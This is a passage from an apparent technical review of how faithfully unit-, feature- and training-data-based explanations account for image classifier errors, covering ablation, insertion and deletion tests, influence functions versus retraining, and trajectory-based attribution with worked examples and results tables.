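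Bacha and George call this retraining, but it is only a single step on a new image. It measures what the network would learn next, while explaining an error requires knowing what the network has already learned. The test also used only helpful images, but the pixels that matter for an error are usually in harmful ones. For harmful images, the test would need to check whether training on the highlighted pixels raises the test loss.

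### Patches, phrases and wrong answers

In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) combine units and training regions in a single method. They study vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They insert a sparse autoencoder into a middle layer of the model and use the features it finds as the units. The same feature can be active at image patches and at words. A feature for bottles, for instance, might be active where a bottle appears in a picture and at the word "bottle" in its caption.

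Their method first estimates a training example's influence on an answer with EK-FAC. It then multiplies each feature's activation at each patch or word by the derivative of the influence with respect to that activation. Suppose the bottle feature has activations of 2 and 1 at two patches of a training photograph, and the derivatives there are 0.3 and 0.2. The patches contribute 0.6 and 0.2 to the influence, and a patch where the feature is inactive contributes nothing. Maps of these values therefore show contributions, unlike Bacha and George's maps.

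Yao and colleagues compare a correct and an incorrect answer from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. The influential training examples and features matched the relevant part of the image for the correct answer, but for the incorrect one they concentrated on something conspicuous that was associated with the mistaken answer. This would be a useful diagnosis, since it suggests that the model used real content in the image, but the wrong content. But as with the retinopathy photographs, there are only two cases, so we can't tell how many correct answers would show the same pattern as the incorrect one.

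The method may also miss some causes of errors. To save computation, Yao and colleagues apply EK-FAC only to the training examples whose gradients have the largest product with the test example's gradient. This excludes examples that strongly oppose the target answer, because their products are negative. If the target is the correct answer, the excluded examples might explain why the model got it wrong.

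There is better evidence that the features matter to the model's answers. Yao and colleagues removed the 256 most influential of 8,192 features in a version of the Gemma model, and 38.3% of its answers to GQA questions changed. Removing the 256 most active features changed only 8.3%. When they kept only the 64 most influential features, the model gave its original answer 75.0% of the time, compared with 48.3% when they kept the 64 most active. These results support the choice of features, but they don't test whether the training examples taught the model to use them. Yao and colleagues list stronger checks against retraining as future work.

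Yao and colleagues train the autoencoder to keep each feature within a few connected areas of an image. On GQA, this reduced the typical share of the image that a feature covers from 69% to 12% in a version of the Qwen model. The resulting maps are easier to read, but they are tidy partly because of this training objective, so they are weak evidence that the original model divides images up in the same way.

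Yao and colleagues also recalculated the influences without the image, which could help explain errors because a model sometimes answers from the question alone. The ranking of features stayed fairly similar, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.80. Removing the image changed which training examples the method considered, but did not consistently reverse their order. The pools of candidate examples selected with and without the image shared only 2% to 15% of their members, and among the examples selected both times, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.85. The overall correlations for training examples were −0.56 to −0.80, but such correlations can be strongly negative simply because different examples were selected. This happens, for instance, if four examples have influences of 2, 1, 0 and 0 with the image and 0, 0, 2 and 1 without it.

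### What a developer can change

A developer who has only the finished network can switch units off or send predictions with unusual scores to a person for checking. In the red square example, switching off unit a would not help the misclassified sheep, because the unit is already at zero. Holding it at 1 would correct the sheep, but it would also raise the sheep score of every cow to at least 4, so the network would classify all the cows as sheep.

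The developer could paint over the red squares in the training photographs and retrain the network. It might be easier to add the square to the same share of cow photographs as sheep photographs, since this doesn't require finding every square. The square would then no longer help the network tell the two animals apart. Either change should make the network rely more on the animals themselves, which the developer can check by testing it on sheep without the square and cows with it.

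The developer has nothing to paint over in the dalmatian photograph, because the whole photograph is a good picture of a dog. Adding photographs of sheep that look like the misclassified one is probably a better remedy. The map suggests that cropping the sheep out of the photograph that shows it with a dog would not help, so the developer probably doesn't need to edit every picture that shows both animals.

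A developer could use the features that a sparse autoencoder finds to edit the model or debug its training data. If a wrong answer depends on a feature for wooden tables, the developer could suppress that feature while the model is running, or search the training data for photographs in which the feature contributes to the same mistake. Yao and colleagues suggest both as future uses, but in their experiments they switch features off only to measure the features' importance, not to correct wrong answers.

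## Whether explanations by units and features are faithful

Suppose a feature map has a large influence on the "sports car" score, and a picture of what it responds to highlights the car's roof. This may not be enough to conclude that the network recognises sports cars by their roofs. That conclusion combines three claims: the score is sensitive to the feature map, the network needs the feature map to give its answer, and the feature map represents roofs.

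Each claim can be true without the others. The red-square unit had a large influence on the sheep score even when it was at zero, so switching it off would have changed nothing. A saturated unit has no influence, but the output can drop sharply when it is removed. A unit can also have a large influence and change the output when removed, yet respond to something other than what a person sees in its picture.

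The claim about sensitivity is the easiest to check. We can change several units slightly, predict the change in the score from their influences, and compare this with the actual change. If two units have influences of 2 and −1 and we raise both by 0.1, the predicted change is +0.1. Infidelity is the average squared error of such predictions over many random changes. Because internal influence is a derivative, its predictions are accurate by definition for tiny changes to a single image, so the check is informative only for larger changes.

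*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a test with larger changes, using 116 features that a sparse autoencoder found in a language model. The researchers pushed the model's activity along each feature and compared the effects with several scores. For a linear classifier, contribution scores such as integrated gradients weakly predicted the size of the effects (correlation 0.26) but not their direction. The classifier's weights, which are its derivatives, predicted the direction with a correlation of 0.41. This fits the earlier distinction between influence and attribution, since pushing a feature up or down tests sensitivity.

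### Switching units off

Researchers use ablation to test whether a network depends on a unit. They record a class score on a set of photographs, set the unit to a fixed value (usually zero), and run the rest of the network again. The drop in the score measures how much the network depended on the unit. As in the earlier experiments, random units and other classes serve as controls.

Ablation is closely related to the derivative. Ablation-CAM, described in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), sets each feature map to zero and divides the resulting drop in the class score by the map's distance from zero. This gives the average slope over that distance, so a saturated unit gets a positive slope even though its derivative is zero.

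Instead of removing the chosen units, researchers can keep only those units, as Leino and colleagues did with their class experts. The two tests can favour different explanations. Suppose a sheep score is 0.6 if the face or the wool is visible, plus 0.4 if grass is visible, and a photograph shows all three. Keeping only the face gives 0.6 and keeping only the grass gives 0.4, so the face seems to matter more. But removing the face leaves the score at 1, because the wool still contributes 0.6, while removing the grass lowers it to 0.6.

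In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of infidelity, the keeping test and the removal test can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that people must justify their choice of test by what the explanation is for. An engineer who plans to correct an error by switching units off needs the removal test. The keeping test is better for finding which cues are enough to trigger the error by themselves.

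Some tests of faithfulness are very weak. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers sometimes check whether the scores add up to the change in output, a test that any method with completeness passes automatically. Even a method that gave all the credit to one random pixel would pass.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) ran one of the closest recent tests of explanations by internal units. They used integrated gradients to measure how much each feature map in ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of feature maps that tend to contribute together, and for each class they took the group that best tracked it.

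Switching off the 2% of feature maps chosen for "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on these spiders and left the other classes largely unaffected. This is good evidence that the network needs those feature maps to recognise black widows, because general damage would have lowered accuracy on the other classes too. Groups based on activations needed more feature maps for the same effect. When only the chosen feature maps were kept, the network could classify black widows accurately but no other class. As with the class experts, it may simply have favoured that label.

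### Inputs the network never met

The standard objection to ablation is that setting units or pixels to zero can create inputs unlike anything in training. Suppose a unit's value lies between 4 and 6 on every real photograph, and the score equals that value in this range. Training did not constrain the score when the unit is at 0, and there the later layers give −20. Zeroing the unit therefore lowers the score by about 25, which makes the unit look far more important than it is on real photographs, where it changes the score by at most 2.

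The objection is weaker when researchers zero a single unit that is often inactive, because zero is a normal value for that unit. It is stronger when they zero thousands of units at once or black out half a photograph.

One reply is to use a different replacement value. Setting the unit above to its average of 5 would change the score by at most 1. But an average can also mislead, because it may act as weak evidence for a feature the photograph doesn't contain. Zhang and McMillan (2025) prefer zeros for this reason. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, they found that replacing the units that supported a score with their averages could make the score rise.

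Researchers can replace removed pixels with those from a blurred copy of the image, or fill each gap from its surroundings. A test called ROAD takes the second approach and adds some noise. It compares removing the highest-ranked pixels first with removing the lowest-ranked first, and averages the difference in the class probability. If the ranking is faithful, the probability should fall much faster when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first.

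The replacement value also affects explanations, and a test that uses the same value can miss the resulting errors. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives no credit to the face of a black-faced sheep, because those pixels are black in both the baseline and the photograph. Painting them black to test the explanation wouldn't change the image, so the test wouldn't reveal the error. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) instead averaged integrated gradients over several baselines of random noise. This method ranked first among 15 on seven of nine measures, ahead of methods that use image generators to construct elaborate paths from baseline to photograph.

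Hooker and co-authors proposed a more thorough reply in 2018, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how far accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on such images, their unfamiliarity is no longer a good explanation for a fall in accuracy.

ROAR scores an explanation by testing a new network, which may use different features from the original. Suppose every sheep in a dataset has both wool and an ear tag, and the original network uses only the tag. A faithful explanation ranks the tag first. But when ROAR removes the tags, the new network learns to use the wool, accuracy stays the same, and the faithful explanation gets the worst possible score. The new network can also learn to recognise a sheep from the shape of the area that was removed. ROAR therefore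 measures how much information about the class a set of pixels holds for any network that could learn from them. Shanklin and colleagues leave it out of their framework because it changes the model instead of testing a fixed one.

### Insertion and deletion scores

The most common tests for explanations of a single image are insertion and deletion. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the regions of the photograph in order of importance, recording the class probability at each step. A deletion test starts from the whole photograph and removes the regions in the same order. The score is the average probability over all steps, so a good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

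Suppose an explanation ranks the four regions of a photograph, from most to least important, as face, body, grass and sky. Inserting the regions in that order changes the probability of "dog" from 0 to 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, an average of 0.52. Deleting them in that order changes it from 0.7 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.22. Reversing the ranking swaps the two scores, because adding the least important regions first produces the same images as removing the most important ones first. A random ranking therefore has equal insertion and deletion scores on average, so the gap between a ranking's two scores shows how much better than chance it is.

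The two scores can rank methods differently. In Zhang and McMillan's comparison on ImageNet, integrated gradients had the best deletion scores and the worst insertion scores of all the methods, probably because its highest-ranked pixels are scattered across the image. Blacking out scattered pixels quickly ruins a photograph, but adding them to a black image doesn't produce anything recognisable.

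Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, used both tests on misclassified ImageNet photographs, with the label that the network wrongly chose as the one to explain. They took 2,000 such photographs for each of three networks and divided each photograph into 50 patches. The gradient methods score pixels, so the researchers combined these scores within each patch. RISE estimates importance by covering the photograph with thousands of random masks. Greedy search builds the ranking directly, by trying every remaining patch at each step and adding the one that helps most. PhaseWin is a faster version that mostly retries the promising patches. These are the results for two of the networks, one of them a version of CLIP, which matches photographs with captions:

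| Method | CLIP ViT-L/14, insertion | CLIP ViT-L/14, deletion | ResNet-101, insertion | ResNet-101, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | .261 | .283 | .275 | .174 |
| Integrated gradients | .247 | .298 | .293 | .162 |
| RISE | .413 | .161 | .373 | .107 |
| Greedy search | .684 | .065 | .667 | .056 |
| PhaseWin | .642 | .071 | .631 | .058 |

On CLIP, both gradient methods have lower insertion scores than deletion scores, so reversing their rankings would have given slightly better results. The search methods perform much better on both networks. PhaseWin performs nearly as well as greedy search, with about 1,000 runs of the network per photograph instead of about 1,750.

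Much of the search methods' lead comes from how they choose patches. At each step, they look for patches that give a high probability when kept and a low one when removed, which is almost exactly what the two tests measure. The table is good evidence that the search works and that gradients are a poor guide to the effect of removing large patches, but much weaker evidence that the chosen patches caused the mistake.

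Two other results from the same experiments support this reading. On ResNet-101, the highest probability of the wrong label during insertion averaged .848 for PhaseWin and .573 for the gradient ranking. Every insertion ends with the whole photograph, so the average probability the network gave the wrong label on whole photographs was at most .573. PhaseWin had therefore found partial images that the network misclassifies more confidently than the whole photographs, perhaps by leaving out the patches that favour the correct label.

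Gu and colleagues also ran the greedy search for the correct label, which the network had rejected. The search reached an insertion score of .436 on ResNet-101, well above the gradient method's .275 for the label the network chose. A high insertion score therefore shows that some patches can produce a label, but not that they produced it in the original photograph. The search can still help explain an error, because if a few patches are enough for the network to recognise the sheep, the evidence was in the photograph and something else outweighed it.

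Zhang and McMillan tested how misleading a high insertion score can be. They optimised a mask over the pixels only to raise this score, and on ResNet-50 it reached .849, compared with .563 for Grad-CAM. They then identified the feature maps that the original prediction needed by switching them off one at a time, most important first, until the probability had halved. With these feature maps off, Grad-CAM kept 43% of its insertion score and the optimised mask kept 82%. Switching off the same number of random feature maps made almost no difference. The mask evidently produced the right answer through parts of the network that had contributed little to the original prediction.

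The same kind of optimisation even made an all-black image produce a requested label in 93% to 100% of attempts on networks like ResNet-50. Zhang and McMillan did not test PhaseWin, where the problem is probably milder because rearranging 50 patches of a real photograph allows much less freedom than adjusting every pixel. Their test would be useful for misclassified photographs because it could show whether the chosen patches affect the prediction through the same units as the original mistake.

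### Faults that researchers planted

A more direct way to test explanations is to create a fault and see whether the explanations reveal it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) did this with a small network that told birds from dogs. It tested maps of important pixels made with 15 methods, but did not test explanations by internal units.

One test used images in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the backgrounds, and correctly classified 97% of backgrounds without any animal. The maps highlighted the backgrounds, so they revealed the fault.

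In another test, they gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. They then compared the maps for such an image from a network trained with its correct label and a network trained with the wrong one. The maps' visual similarity, measured by SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures, ranged from .73 to .99 across the methods. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps might be ineffective for finding mislabelled images.

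That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't follow that the maps were unfaithful. If both networks rely on the animal's head but label it differently, faithful maps of the two would look alike. SSIM is also a lenient measure. For pictures of clothing, gradient maps from a network trained on clothing and from one trained on handwritten digits had an SSIM of .70, although their rankings of the pixels were unrelated.

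Training-data influence did better at finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues ranked the training images by self-influence and had to check 11% of them on average to find a mislabelled one, compared with about 50% for a random order and about 5% for a perfect ranking.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a separate network that identified dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, predicted labels and maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling the network. Across the three methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network and 1, 2 and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. But participants rejected the faulty network mainly because its predicted labels were wrong, not because of the maps.

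Participants were less decisive about a network that relied on backgrounds, with medians of 2, 2 and 3, even though most noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected. Most people can recognise some dog breeds, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that participants might use the maps more in a task where they can't judge the labels themselves.

In another test, they replaced the trained parameters of VGG16 with random ones, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. If a map stays the same, it can't depend on what those layers had learned. Maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed when the higher layers were random. These methods alter the gradient calculation, for example by discarding negative values, and their maps can look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects.

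Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. A method that used the network's parameters to generate random noise would pass, because its maps would change with the parameters. For explanations by units, randomising the layers after the slice should change the influences but not the pictures of the units, because a unit's value depends only on the layers before the slice. So a unit's clear picture of a car's roof would look the same even if the later layers did not use that unit.

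Researchers can also use planted features to find out which tests of explanations are worth using. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, so only the shape could reveal the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy. For ten explanation methods on four networks, the researchers then calculated how well each test's scores agreed with the overlap between the method's map and the true shape.

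Average Drop, a widely used test that keeps the highlighted pixels and measures the loss of confidence, agreed least with the ground truth. A map that highlights the entire image gets a perfect score on it. ROAD did much better, and the researchers built the best test on these images by combining ROAD with two other measures. The ground truth is still somewhat uncertain, because a network might recognise a triangle from one corner. A map that highlighted only that corner would be faithful but would overlap poorly with the whole shape.

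### What a unit stands for

None of these tests can establish that a feature map represents roofs. A picture of what activates a unit can suggest that it does, but researchers would also need to show that the map responds to roofs in new photographs and not to other things in the same place.

Such pictures also leave out what suppresses the unit. In *What is Missing?* (2026), researchers pasted small image patches into photographs. For each unit in a network's final layer, they compared the patches that activated it least with random patches. The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 feature maps in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. A feature map that seems to detect hard roofs may therefore also respond to the absence of open seats, which would be just as useful for telling a sports car from a convertible.

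*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) links what a feature map's picture shows to how much the classifier relies on that feature map. The researchers reconstructed an image from each feature map and ranked the feature maps by how much of the reconstruction fell on the tail of one Birman cat. When they switched off 70% of the feature maps, the class probability was 0.61 if they started with those most concentrated on the tail, 0.83 if they went in random order, and 0.88 if they started with the least concentrated. The ranking from this one photograph also worked for other cats of the breed.

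This is evidence that the network relies on these feature maps more than on others, but they might respond to long fur or the edge of the body instead of tails. If they do respond to tails, switching them off should have much less effect for cats whose tails are out of view.

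## Whether explanations by training data are faithful

Suppose an influence score ranks a photograph of a dalmatian as the most harmful training example for the misclassified sheep. Whether the score is right depends on which measurement it should agree with. We could retrain the network from scratch without the dalmatian and see how the loss on the sheep changes, or retrain many times with and without the dalmatian and compare the average losses. We could replay the original training run exactly, omitting only the dalmatian. Or we could start from the trained network, adjust it to fit the dalmatian slightly worse, and measure how its predictions change.

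Retraining from scratch without an example and continuing training without it can give completely different results, even for a model with two weights. Let the prediction be ax₁ + bx₂, with a and b both starting at 0, and let the training examples be (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with a target of 1. Training moves both weights to 1. If we retrain from scratch without the second example, b stays at 0, so the prediction for a test input of (0, 1) drops from 1 to 0. If we instead continue from the trained weights without that example, the prediction stays at 1 because the model already fits the remaining example perfectly. The classical influence score of the second example is also 0, because an example that the model fits perfectly has zero gradient, even though the model learned everything it knows about x₂ from that example.

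### Agreement with retraining

Koh and Liang compared influence scores with leave-one-out retraining in 2017. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the two had a correlation of .86 across the 100 most influential training images for a misclassified digit. But they retrained this network from its existing weights, for 30,000 steps per removed image, so the test could not detect the kind of influence hidden in the two-weight model.

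In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether influence scores still agree with retraining in larger networks. They started with a small dataset of flower measurements, for which they could calculate the exact Hessian. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared the scores of the top sixth of the training examples with the results of retraining. In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was .97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and .51 without it. The correlation fell from .82 to .56 when they widened a network from 8 to 50 units. It also fell as they added layers, while the largest curvature of the loss rose. Solving for the inverse Hessian step by step instead of exactly made little difference, so most of the error did not come from that approximation.

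They then trained larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and compared the scores of the 40 most influential training images with retraining. The table gives the rank correlations:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
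|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | .87 | .82 | .35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | .51 | .29 | .12 | .69 | .46 | .09 |
| VGG13 | .44 | .18 | .31 | .63 | .63 | .73 |
| VGG14 | .26 | .22 | .11 | .59 | .41 | .64 |
| ResNet-18 | .26 | .35 | .11 | .42 | .26 | .69 |
| ResNet-50 | .22 | .19 | .13 | .36 | .09 | .14 |

Larger networks generally have lower correlations. Weight decay raised the correlation for every network on MNIST but lowered it for three of the five on CIFAR-10. Each correlation in the table is for a single test image. With 40 training images, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation between about −.31 and .31 in 95% of cases, so many of the differences could be chance. In a separate experiment with a small network, the correlation ranged from .38 to .92 depending on the test image.

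In that experiment, the agreement also depended on which training images were checked. It was good for the 100 highest-scoring images and much worse for 100 images from the 30th percentile of the scores. This matters less to someone who wants only the highest-scoring images, but a correlation measured on those images is weak evidence about the rest of the ranking.

On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues picked two test photographs and, for each, continued training a ResNet-50 for two passes through the data, leaving out one of the 50 most influential training photographs each time. The correlations between estimated influence and the measured change in loss were all below .15. They suspected that the retraining results were unreliable, so they also ran the two extra passes without removing anything. The loss on one test photograph fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing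 one of 1.2 million photographs may well change the loss by less than this, in which case the experiment mostly measured the effect of extra training.

A low correlation between influence scores and retraining results can mean that the scores are wrong, that the retraining results are noisy, or that the two measure different things. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also considered it unclear why influence functions are fragile, and examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate the scores.

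### The question that influence functions answer

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained weights, and it accounts for the whole disagreement in the two-weight model. The proximity gap comes from damping, which in effect penalises moving the parameters away from their trained values. The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early, because a network that resumes training keeps improving no matter which example is removed. The other two parts are calculation errors. Linearisation error comes from treating the effect of a large change in an example's weight as linear, and solver error comes from approximating the product with the inverse Hessian.

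Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured how much each part changed the network's outputs. For logistic regression, all five parts were small. For neural networks, the three gaps were much larger than the two errors. They therefore concluded that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question, which concerns the proximal Bregman response function. This is the set of parameters θ that minimises

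(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ is the list of trained parameters, whether or not training has converged, f(θ, xᵢ) is the output on training example i, and z is the example to remove. The Bregman divergence D measures how far an output has moved from the trained network's output:

D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ) · (y − yˢ)

For a squared-error loss of ½(y − t)², this is ½(y − yˢ)², so the first term is like a training loss with the trained network's own predictions as the labels. It keeps the predictions on the training data close to what they were. The second term pushes the network to do worse on z, and the third keeps the parameters near their trained values. Without the second term, the trained parameters already minimize the objective, so extra training can't affect the result.

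Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with this response and with both kinds of retraining, using networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. These are the rank correlations for the change in test loss:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | .01 | .35 | .99 |
| LeNet | .12 | .25 | .52 |
| AlexNet | −.08 | .58 | .99 |
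| VGG13 | −.07 | −.51 | .77 |
| ResNet-20 | −.06 | .09 | .76 |

None of the correlations with retraining from scratch differs clearly from zero. They are much lower than those reported for small networks by Koh and Liang and by Basu and colleagues, probably in part because Bae and colleagues removed random examples. The earlier tests removed the examples with the highest scores, whose effects should be easier to detect. The results on depth also differ. Bae and colleagues saw no strong relationship between a network's depth and the size of the five parts, though they also found that weight decay reduces the disagreement.

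The last column shows that the calculation is usually accurate, so a developer can trust an influence score as an estimate of the proximal Bregman response. But the response may not identify the example that caused an error. In the two-weight model, the response to removing the second example is zero, as is its influence score. More generally, the response reflects what the network has not yet learned from an example and leaves out what it has already learned, which also matters when asking what caused an error.

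This difference probably matters most for examples that the network has memorised. When Feldman and Zhang removed such images and retrained from scratch, accuracy fell sharply on the test images that depended on them. A network that has memorised an image fits it well, so the network may change little in response to the image's removal, even though it would not have learned the label without that image.

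Bae and colleagues argue that many uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require agreement with retraining. That seems right for ranking suspicious labels, since a person will check them anyway. The proximal Bregman response is also a reasonable guide for a developer who plans to adjust the trained network slightly instead of training a new one. But if the developer wants to know whether the network would have misclassified the sheep if it hadn't been trained on the dalmatian, agreement with the proximal Bregman response can't replace retraining.

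### Randomness in training

Training starts from random parameters and usually processes the examples in a random order, so two networks trained on the same photographs can label the sheep differently. Suppose the loss on the sheep varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that removing the dalmatian lowers the average loss by 0.01. The difference in loss between one run with the dalmatian and one without it then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, much larger than the effect. We would need about 800 runs of each kind for the difference between the averages to be twice its standard error.

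The same noise limits how well any score can agree with single retraining runs. If the true effects of different training photographs also have a standard deviation of 0.01, even a perfect list of these effects would correlate at only about .10 with the results of one retraining run per photograph.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds that leave-one-out retraining is a noisy standard but not an invalid one. It treats each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible networks, and defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without that example in the training set. Near-zero correlations such as those in the "from scratch" column therefore don't show whether influence functions predict the average effect. Using the same starting parameters for every run, as Bae and colleagues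 did, probably removes only part of the noise.

One can compare two distributions by subtracting their averages, subtracting their variances, or calculating the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the results in one distribution to turn it into the other. In a small curve-fitting problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point changed the average prediction most, while removing a different point produced the largest Wasserstein distance. Removing the second point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. They also used influence functions to find MNIST images whose removal should make a measurement vary less, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

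This kind of influence could help explain an error that occurs in only some runs. Suppose the loss on the sheep is always 1.0 when a certain photograph is in the training set, but without it the loss is 0.2 in half of the runs and 1.8 in the other half. The average is 1.0 either way, so comparing averages would assign the photograph no influence, even though removing it makes the loss vary between runs.

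*f-INE* turns the comparison into a hypothesis test, which measures how easily one could tell from the results whether training included the example. The paper illustrates the problem with two harmful examples. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the other raises it by 1 point in a tenth of the runs. The average gain is the same, but someone who retrains only once will probably benefit only from removing the first.

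The strength of the influence is a number μ:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

α is the rate at which the test wrongly decides that the example was missing, β is the rate at which it overlooks that the example was missing, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. If both error rates are 50%, the test is only guessing and μ is 0. If both are 16%, μ is about 2. The sign shows the direction of the effect. The researchers prove that a single number is enough when training consists of many similar steps, because the outcomes then behave like two normal curves that differ only in position.

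They also show how unstable ordinary scores can be. They trained the same network on MNIST images twice, changing only which of the first two images of the digit 1 came first. One of these images got a high influence score when it appeared early and a much lower one when it appeared later.

Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the method uses only one. At each pass through the data, it compares the test example's gradient with the gradients of a batch that includes the training example and a batch that doesn't. It therefore measures variation between stages of one run instead of variation between runs, and the two may differ. Subtracting an auxiliary network's signals makes the stages less dependent on each other, but they still belong to the same run.

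f-INE's scores vary less when training is repeated. On a Llama language model, their variation across three runs, relative to their average, was 64% smaller than for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. This stability is useful, but stable scores can still be wrong. The mislabelled-digit test doesn't show whether f-INE's scores are accurate, because f-INE found only slightly more of the wrong labels than influence functions and almost the same number as TracIn, and a method can find wrong labels without accurately predicting the results of retraining.

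### Following one training run

Another way to deal with randomness is to hold it fixed. A run can be replayed with the same starting parameters and the same order of examples, but with one example omitted from one update. *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this replay as the standard for judging methods that follow the run. It measures what the example did to this particular network, which is close to what an engineer wants to know about a particular error. However, it covers only one update, and an image is normally used in many.

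For ordinary gradient descent with step size η, the standard estimate for an example used at step t is

η × ∇L(test)ᵀ (I − ηH_last) … (I − ηH_next) ∇L(train)

where I is the identity matrix. The training gradient gives the change that the example made at step t. Each bracket shows what a later step did to that change, using the Hessian H of that step's batch. With one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.1, every later step shrinks the change by a tenth. After 10 steps 35% of it remains, and after 50 steps only 0.5%.

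Most modern networks train with AdamW, which carries momentum from one step to the next and scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. Deng and colleagues found that using the formula for ordinary gradient descent on such networks was a major source of error, and derived a version for AdamW. These are the rank correlations with exact replays for two kinds of network trained on MNIST:

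| Network | Step size | Ordinary formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.001 | .075 | .205 |
| Fully connected | 0.0001 | .242 | .294 |
| Fully connected | 0.00001 | .715 | .786 |
| Convolutional | 0.001 | .015 | .090 |
| Convolutional | 0.0001 | .122 | .511 |
| Convolutional | 0.00001 | .526 | .791 |

The correct formula helps in every case, but at a step size of 0.001, a common setting for AdamW, the correlations are still very low. Random differences between runs can't explain this, because the replays keep the random choices fixed. Most of the remaining error comes from estimating the change in the parameters with a straight line. This error grows with the step size and with the number of steps taken after the example is used, so the estimates were best for examples used near the end of training. The high correlations at the smallest step size may be less useful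 than they look, because a network trained with steps a hundred times smaller learns much less unless training runs longer.

The correlations were higher for language models. With the AdamW formula, they were .73 to .84 for GPT-2 and .28 to .67 for a Llama model with about a billion parameters, depending on the step size. So following the training run can work well in some settings, but this needs to be checked in each case.

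Deng and colleagues did not test SOURCE or MAGIC, two other methods that follow the training run, and they leave open how far their analysis applies to MAGIC. MAGIC's exact derivative avoids errors in carrying a change forward from step to step, but it can still mislead about the effect of removing an example completely. In the two-weight model, halving the second example's weight only slows b's progress towards 1, so the derivative is almost zero after long training, but removing the example leaves b at 0.

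TracIn gives a more sensible result in this case. It adds up the progress made at each step, so with a loss of half the squared error and very small steps, it attributes the whole drop in the loss on (0, 1), from 0.5 to 0, to the second example. TracIn ignores how later steps alter that progress, but this is harmless here because the two examples affect different weights.

After long training, the classical influence function can become almost the same as the exact derivative. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove this for training that settles into a local minimum with gradually shrinking steps, except for movement in directions where the loss is flat. On a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 0.9 late in training. This justifies influence functions better than the original argument did, because it allows the loss to have many minima.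 But it justifies them as an estimate of a derivative, so it still has the problem with complete removal.

### The linear datamodelling score

Researchers often test influence scores on groups of training examples, because removing a group has a larger effect than removing one example. They draw many random subsets of the training data, train networks on each, and record an output for a test image, such as its loss. They then add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset to predict how the subsets will rank on that output. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs, usually averaged over many test images.

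For instance, suppose training photographs A, B and C have helpful scores of 3, 1 and −2. The pairs AB, AC and BC then have totals of 4, 1 and −1, so AB should give the lowest test loss and BC the highest. If retraining on these pairs gives losses of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, the predicted ranking is correct for AB but reverses AC and BC, and the linear datamodelling score is 0.5.

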